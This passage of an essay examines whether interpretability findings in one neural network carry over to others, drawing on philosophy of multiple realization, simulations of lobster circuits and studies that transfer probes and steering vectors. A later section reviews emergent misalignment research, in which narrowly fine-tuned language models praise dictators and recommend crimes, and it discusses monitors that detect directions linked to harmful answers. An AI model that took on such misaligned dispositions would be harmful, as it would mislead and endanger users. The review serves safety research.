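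So Block expects some features to carry over from one basis to another and others not to. One that should carry over is a pattern the psychologist Roger Shepard found in pigeons looking at colors and in people listening to Morse code. Once an animal or a person has learned a response to one stimulus, the probability of giving it to another falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less alike. Shepard showed that this would be good design for almost any creature. A feature that might not carry over appeared in American pilots in the Second World War, who sometimes felt pain again from old dental work done without local anesthetic when they flew in unpressurized planes. Evolution is very unlikely to have selected for that. It probably depends on how human nerves happen to be arranged, and a creature with a different basis for pain might have nothing like it.

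Block concludes that being a kind is relative and comes in degrees. Pain can be a good category for predicting one sort of feature and a poor one for predicting another. Even jade, which is two different minerals, has some predictive use as a category, because minerals that look alike are slightly more likely to be alike in other ways.

This fits the addition networks better than Kim's all-or-nothing picture. McCracken and colleagues found the same kind of single-wave neurons across several architectures. Morwani and colleagues' theorem about margins covers only one type of network, but it is the sort of constraint Block has in mind. The pizza algorithm's weak pairs are more like the pilots' dental pain, because they come from one particular way of computing the sum.

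Block admits nobody knows how strong the constraints on minds are. For small networks, we can find out by retraining them. In Yip and colleagues' 151 networks with constant attention, the same general method appeared in most runs, which suggests a fairly strong constraint given that architecture. Block also warns that it's easy to invent a story about why evolution would favor a trait. For example, pain that grabs attention seems useful, but it could hinder someone with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear. Guesses about what training favors can fail in the same way, as Chughtai and colleagues' guess about their networks' representations did.

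### Corkscrews

Kim, Fodor and Block all assume that mental states have many different bases. Some philosophers now question this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that many supposed cases of multiple realization are just variation within one kind.

By their standard, two things realize the same kind in different ways only if they do the same job by relevantly different means. Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminum, don't qualify because the difference in metal has nothing to do with how they pull a cork. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two geared arms are a better example. The difference also has to go beyond the ordinary variation among members of a kind. No two human eyes are exactly alike, but these small differences don't make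 each eye a different way of seeing.

By this standard, two networks that differ only in the order of their units are like the steel and aluminum corkscrews. Two clock networks with different frequencies probably show variation within a kind, since the frequencies are interchangeable when the modulus is prime. The clock and the pizza are the best candidates for real multiple realization, because multiplying and averaging are different ways to compute the same sum.

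Even then, the two might share a deeper causal feature. In earlier work, as Rosenberg summarizes it, Shapiro argued that if such a feature enables each of the different bases to do the job, we can reduce the job to that feature. McCracken and colleagues' single-wave neurons could be such a feature, but only if they explain how both networks get the right answer.

Rosenberg objects that Shapiro left out natural selection, the most important source of multiple realization in nature. Selection favors structures for their effects, so it can keep several that produce the same effect in causally different ways. Training is similar in that the loss depends on a network's outputs and not directly on how it computes them. But training also tends to favor some internal solutions over others, for example through a penalty on large weights, so we can't tell from the argument about selection whether training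 leaves a little variety or a lot.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Biologists have studied this kind of variety in the nerve circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in a repeating three-part sequence called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the connection strengths and the cells' electrical properties.

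About 450,000 of the simulated circuits, or roughly 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real lobsters. Some of these had nearly indistinguishable rhythms despite very different connection strengths and cell properties. Prinz, Bucher and Marder concluded that healthy animals could also differ considerably in these properties. The simulation shows that many settings would work, but not how common each is in lobsters, because the researchers chose the settings from a regular grid without modeling how they develop in an animal. Similarly, counting the possible solutions to a training task doesn't show how often training produces each one.

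The variety matters for how biologists build models. A common method was to measure each property in several animals and put the averages into one model. Jorge Golowasch, Mark Goldman, Larry Abbott and Marder tested this with a simulated neuron in *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (2002). They collected many versions of the neuron that fired one spike per burst, then built a new one from the average of their settings. The new neuron fired three spikes per burst, because the working settings formed a curved region and their average lay outside it. Averaging the two toy networks with swapped units failed for a similar reason.

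Marder and others have therefore recommended measuring several properties in the same animal where possible, and building a population of models instead of a single average one. The equivalent for neural networks is to work out the mechanism in each of several training runs before summarizing across runs.

Polger and Shapiro might not call the lobster circuits multiple realizations, because the model always has the same three cells and the same kinds of connections, and only the strengths vary. But an average can fail even when every case belongs to one kind, so the size and shape of the variation matter more here than the label.

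Trott cites Prinz and colleagues as evidence that biological circuits differ in mechanism. Every brain is unique, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, but neuroscientists still draw conclusions about rodent brains or human brains. They match cells across brains with imperfect methods that they keep revising.

### Whether neural networks can share a belief

Philosophers applied a similar argument to neural networks two years before Kim's paper. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to judge 16 simple statements true or false, including one that dogs have fur. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. Both networks judged the statement about dogs correctly, but their weights were quite different, and no separate part of either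 network stored that information.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that indefinitely many networks could store the fact that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that a theory of such networks could describe and use to generalize about them. In everyday psychology, we treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a real category and make predictions about them. If our brains work like these networks, they argued, there may be no such category, and perhaps no such thing as a belief.

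Different weights are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, because networks with very different weights can compute in the same way. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell gave a better-supported answer in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained networks to classify colors, varying the color encoding and the number of hidden units. They compared the distances between hidden-layer states and found that different networks often placed the same colors close together. So networks can share a describable internal feature even when their weights don't match. Like later measures of this kind, this comparison shows a match in representation, but not necessarily in mechanism.

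### Whether a shared goal needs a shared basis

Goals raise the same problem. For example, three robots might learn to return to a charging station that is always in the northeast corner of the room during training. One searches for a route forward from its current position, another searches backward from the station, and the third heads for the northeast corner. In the training room, all three reach the station every time.

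On a functional account, a state is a goal if it plays the right role, which is to combine with information about the surroundings to produce actions that tend to bring about a certain result. Kim, writing about pain, says that on a functionalist view what all pains have in common is a pattern of connections to inputs, outputs and other internal states. The two searching robots can share a goal in this sense although their searches work differently. The corner robot behaved the same way in training, but it doesn't share the goal, because the role also covers what a system would do in other circumstances, and this robot would ignore a station that had moved.

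It is less clear how much of the pattern has to match. Kim notes that some versions of functionalism define every mental state by its place in a complete psychological theory. Humans and Martians could then share no mental state unless the same complete theory were true of both. If this standard were applied to networks, shared goals would be very rare. A looser version that requires only the main connections to match is closer to how people usually talk about goals.

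Other philosophers tie goals to a particular kind of internal structure. Fodor held that to want something is to have an internal representation of it that plays a certain part in one's mental processes. To attribute the goal to each robot on this account, we would have to find a representation of the charging station in it and show that the representation guides its choices. Both searching robots could meet this condition even if they stored the representation in different units, because they don't have to share every step of the computation. A robot with a huge table of memorized movements might not meet it, even if it reached the station from every starting point tested.

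The accounts differ in what they let us predict. Suppose the station is moved to the south wall. A robot that has the goal in the functional sense will go south, but training behavior alone can't tell us whether it has that goal. We'd also have to know how it behaves in cases like this one. The structural account lets us predict from what we find inside the robots that the two searching robots should go south and the corner robot northeast. But that prediction is only as good as the evidence that the structure controls the robot's actions. In the study of question-forming networks by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, an attention pattern helped predict which grammatical rule a model followed, yet disrupting the pattern barely changed the model's answers.

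Different behavior on new inputs doesn't always mean different goals, either. In a room full of dead ends, the robot that searches forward might run out of battery while the one that searches backward arrives in time. It would be odd to say that only one of them was trying to reach the station. They have the same goal, but their different mechanisms give them different abilities.

So a shared goal probably doesn't need a causal basis that is the same in every detail, but it does need more than the same behavior in training. A shared goal also supports only some predictions, as Block's account would suggest. We can expect any robot that has the goal to look for a station that has moved, because doing so is close to being part of what the goal is. But we can't assume that the same change would remove the goal from every robot. Suppose engineers find that erasing one stored image of the station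 stops the forward-searching robot from returning. The backward-searching robot might store the station as a point on a map, in which case erasing an image wouldn't stop it.

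## What a finding in one model supports about another

Researchers who find a mechanism in one neural network need some reason to think a second network shares it before they try to change the second network's behavior by intervening on that mechanism. They could check a sample of similar networks, find a theory of why such networks would develop the mechanism, or test the second network directly.

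### Choosing the population

A claim about "other models" must specify a population, the set of models it covers. Trott treats a model as the product of its architecture, starting weights and training data. Any of these can vary, so one GPT-2 model belongs to many populations, and studying it alone doesn't show which of them share its mechanism. Trott points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. The available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so they cover the range of possible models unevenly.

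Different claims need different samples:

| Claim | What researchers need to sample |
|---|---|
| This model does the task this way | Prompts, and repeated searches of the same model |
| This training setup produces the mechanism | Seeds, with everything else fixed |
| Models in this family have the mechanism | Seeds at several sizes |
| Language models have the mechanism | Families with different developers, designs and data |
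| The next version will have the mechanism | Past versions, plus a reason to expect the pattern to continue |

A claim about future versions of a model is the hardest to support because nobody can sample them, and a developer may change the data, the architecture and the training method all at once.

Researchers who name too broad a population risk the mistake in Kim's jade example, where every sample turned out to be the same mineral. Biderman and colleagues note that the training data developers release or describe is often at least 90% English, yet papers on the resulting models usually make claims about "language models" in general. The Bender Rule is a convention that researchers should state which languages they studied. Researchers who study circuits could likewise state the seeds, sizes and families of their models.

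Biderman and colleagues also describe a confusion about populations in data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behavior. One approach estimates an example's average effect across models retrained on reshuffled data, while another estimates its effect on one particular model in the run that produced it. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so one that came last in the actual run could matter a lot to that model but very little on average over reshuffled runs.

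### How much a string of successes establishes

Suppose a share $q$ of the runs in a population lack a mechanism. If researchers pick $n$ runs at random, the chance that all of them have it is $(1-q)^n$. Once all $n$ runs have shown the mechanism, values of $q$ that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to believe. The largest value that remains is

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all with the mechanism | Upper bound on the share without it (95% confidence) | Chance that the next run has it, starting from no opinion |
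|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 67% |
| 5 | 45% | 86% |
| 9 | 28% | 91% |
| 50 | 6% | 98% |

Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 runs, and to 1% takes 299. One exception among 50 runs raises the bound from 6% to about 9%.

The bound is a worst case, not a forecast. The last column uses the rule of succession, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which assumes that every share from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. Under that rule, one success makes the probability of another 2/3, and someone with a good reason to expect convergence could be more confident. But a safety claim often depends on the worst case, and a single run does very little to rule that out.

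If Bali and colleagues had been checking for one particular mechanism, their 50 refits of each small configuration would have supported a bound of 6%. Their 5 refits of GPT-2 Small with each optimizer would have supported a bound of only 45%.

The calculation assumes that the test for the mechanism is accurate. If a network without the mechanism still passes with probability $f$, the bound becomes

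$$q_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{1-f}$$

With $f = 0.5$, the bound rises from 6% to 12% for 50 runs and from 45% to 90% for 5 runs. False positives are a realistic worry, since networks that add modulo 53 passed tests for a coset circuit they could not contain.

Researchers also have to specify the mechanism before they start counting. If they discover it in one model and then find it in four more, only those four runs count, because the first model was certain to have it, and the bound is 53%.

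The bound applies only to the population the runs came from, however many runs there are. Trott found previous-token attention in 36 Pythia models, nine at each of four sizes. Pooling them gives a bound of 8%, but that bound applies to an equal mix of the four sizes. For any one of those sizes the bound is 28%, and the sample gives no bound for a model with 12 billion parameters.

### A theory or a test instead of more runs

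It is impractical to train a large language model 299 times to study one circuit, but a theory of why the mechanism has to arise can partly substitute for the repeated runs. Biderman and colleagues illustrate this with an example from biology. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 cm long. Its pollinator had to be able to reach the nectar, so Darwin predicted a moth with a long enough tongue, though he had never seen one. More than four decades later, someone found such a moth.

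For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues proved that the largest margin requires single-frequency waves, though a new network may not meet the theorem's assumptions. Informal theories are a riskier basis for predicting what a new network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues expected training to avoid five-dimensional representations, but their networks learned them.

Researchers can also avoid sampling by testing each new model. Zhong and colleagues' two measures for distinguishing the clock and pizza algorithms run automatically on any trained network of the right form, and a score for previous-token heads needs only the attention weights on some ordinary text. Trott argues that even if such tests were good enough to remove the need to generalize, researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike to make sense of the results. A test also needs validation before anyone relies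 on it in a new model, because automated circuit searches can disagree with each other even on the same model. Biderman and colleagues suggest checking explanations on inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

Even a test that accurately detects a mechanism in another model may not show how much that model relies on it. Induction heads are Biderman and colleagues' main success story, because researchers have linked them to in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt) over the course of training and in several settings. But later work found that models rely on these heads less as they memorize individual tasks in their weights, so another model could have the same heads and use them less.

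### Carrying probes and steering vectors between models

Researchers may also be able to transfer a finding by fitting a map between two models' internal activity. They usually test this with probes and steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's internal activity. A steering vector is a direction added to that activity to push the model toward some behavior.

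Steering vectors transfer poorly between models when they are copied without first being mapped to the new model's internal coordinates. McCann made three vectors in one seed of Pythia-70m, for positive sentiment, names and large numbers, and added them unchanged to other seeds. Each vector disturbed the other models' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. This ratio measures only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the text became more positive, for example, or just worse. But a vector whose strength is this unpredictable isn't usable, and the result fits McCann's finding that the seeds' internal coordinates differ by something like a random rotation. One vector transferred almost perfectly between McCann's toy models, with a ratio of 1.02, but those models shared frozen output weights that fixed the vector's direction.

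Models of different sizes can't share a vector at all without a map, because their activity has different numbers of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2). The map has the form

$$h_B \approx P h_A + b$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activity on the same text, $P$ is a matrix and $b$ is a fixed offset. They fitted a second map in the opposite direction and penalized the pair for failing to undo each other.

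The researchers tested the maps by using them to connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of a second. The loss was 8% to 39% higher than when the second model ran alone. Connecting GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 and well above the medium model's 2.77. The map evidently preserved most of what the small model had computed, but it couldn't add anything the small model hadn't computed.

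How well transfer worked then depended on what they transferred:

- **Probes** did well. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on mapped activity from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on the larger model.
- **Steering vectors** gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues made vectors that switch a reply from English to another language, and moved them from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model. Results clustered at two extremes, with some languages working about as well as with the larger model's own vectors and others hardly at all.
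- **Dictionaries** from sparse autoencoders transferred poorly on their own, leaving 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained in Gemma. They were still useful as a starting point, and cut the computation needed to train a new dictionary by 30% to 50% in Pythia.

A successful probe doesn't guarantee a successful intervention. A probe can work if the information is present anywhere in the second model's activations, but a steering vector's effect also depends on how that model's later layers use the information.

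*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also carries steering vectors from small models to larger ones, but its formula adds the offset $b$ to the mapped vector. Chen and colleagues leave it out, which seems right. A steering vector is the difference between two states, and the offset cancels:

$$(P h_1 + b) - (P h_2 + b) = P(h_1 - h_2)$$

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) took directions that affect unsafe tool use in small models and mapped them to larger models in the same family, including one with 70 billion parameters. They fitted the maps using only harmless inputs.

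These maps let researchers reuse a finding in a particular second model if they have access to its activity. They don't support a prediction about a third model whose activity nobody has examined. The two models in each pair also come from the same family, so the successes provide little evidence about transfer between families, such as between Gemma and GPT-2.

### Whether misaligned fine-tunes share a direction

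The closest existing case to a shared goal is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley et al. (2025) discovered the effect when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Other teams have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports.

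Models that become misaligned in separate fine-tuning runs may or may not have undergone the same internal change. The standard way to compare them is to subtract each model's average activity during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones, which gives a "misalignment direction". Fine-tunes of one base model largely keep its internal coordinates, so researchers can compare these directions without fitting a rotation first. In 2025, Soligo et al. reported that directions from different fine-tunes were very similar, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and described the representation as convergent.

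*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives some of the best evidence for a shared cause. Nadaf studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and three published fine-tunes of it, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. All three fine-tunes shifted the model's activity in nearly the same direction, with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

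Nadaf also looked for the cause in the original model, before any fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same replies after each of two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activity gave a small set of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace. Removing this subspace from the activity throughout a new fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

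These effects are large, but they don't show that the subspace is the whole mechanism. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have kept the training from working at all. The random subspace was the same size as the real one but didn't carry the same amount of the model's activity.

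Similar directions could still arise from different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this with three fine-tunes of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same kinds of advice. They copied each attention head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one at a time, and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the activity toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average, or about 0.014 if drawn only from the six layers containing the selected heads.

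They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In another test, the researchers moved the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another. The transplanted outputs had 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of the receiving model's own, so the heads seem partly interchangeable. These tests used only nine prompts, and the example answers used to measure a transplant's effect all came from the medical model. The heads may also coincide simply because all three models started with the same ones. A base model trained from another seed might do the same work in different places.

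Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found where the sharing breaks down. They compared directions from fine-tunes whose training data had different formats:

| Base model | Fine-tunes compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
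| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the aesthetic tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

An intervention derived from one model could make another model's behavior worse. The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A comparison with removing a random direction would show how much of that rise is specific to the insecure-code direction.

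This doesn't contradict the matching directions that Nadaf found or the shared heads that Haseeb and Tahir found, because all the fine-tuned models they compared had been trained on advice. Those comparisons support an inference from one advice-trained model to another with the same base. Adding more advice datasets would have made the direction look more universal without revealing the exception, just as Kim could not have learned about nephrite by testing more jadeite.

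Li and colleagues propose predicting harmful answers from how close a question is to the fine-tuning data. They measured this distance for 822 questions in the base model's activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If this holds up, researchers could predict some of what a new fine-tune will do from its data, without assuming it shares a direction with earlier ones.

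These models may not even share a behavior. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. Two models that both misbehave 30% of the time may therefore have different dispositions.

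Internal signs of misalignment can also be unreliable within one model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. Earlier work had linked misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn about 200 steps into the first phase but not in the later ones, and concluded that these signs don't consistently track behavior. The behavior also depended on superficial features of the data. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist becoming misaligned again, but the good answers had been much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned a second time.

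### When one model is the right thing to study

Bali and colleagues argue that circuits from a single model "risk being stochastic artifacts" and want AI safety research to move beyond studying one instance at a time. In one of their examples, researchers train a model on data about a disease, find a circuit that affects its diagnoses, and might take the circuit as a clue to the disease, even though another seed would have produced a different circuit. Bali and colleagues are clearly right about this case, because the claim is about the disease and the model is only a means of studying it. Replication across seeds wouldn't be enough to support such a claim, though. Every retrained model could rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions, and we would still learn nothing from the ink about what causes cancer.

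Biderman and colleagues argue more broadly that a scientific theory has to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same from one model to another. The claim "Neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level if another run uses different neurons. They accept that explaining why a finished model gave a certain output is useful to companies, for example for compliance, but consider it scientifically limited. They also think that patching finished models one at a time lets the same safety failures recur, because it doesn't address how training produced those failures.

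The opposing view is that interpretability can aim to describe individual cases, as a biographer does. Trott grants that generalization isn't a concern on this view, but thinks most researchers in the field do want general findings. The case for studying one model is strongest when millions of people use it. Suppose its developer finds a direction that becomes active before harmful answers, and builds a monitor to detect it. Even if only one retraining run in a hundred would have produced that direction, the monitor works just as well, because this model has it. The developer needs to sample inputs instead of seeds, so fifty retraining runs would be a poor use of money.

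Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that developers under pressure to release models can't wait for a complete theory, and say that a science of training should supplement immediate safeguards. So the two sides disagree less about the deployed model than about what conclusions a study of it can support beyond that model.

In practice, claims about one model often depend on evidence from others. The developer may have chosen the monitoring method because it worked on small test models, in which case they are already assuming that it will also work on the deployed model. The model also changes whenever the developer fine-tunes it. A small update may well leave the direction unchanged, but in the Olmo experiments, two fine-tunes of one base model differed enough that an intervention based on one made the other worse. The developer can retest the monitor after each update, which takes far less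 compute than retraining from many seeds. However, this requires examples of the harmful behavior from the new version, and there will be few of them if the model rarely misbehaves.
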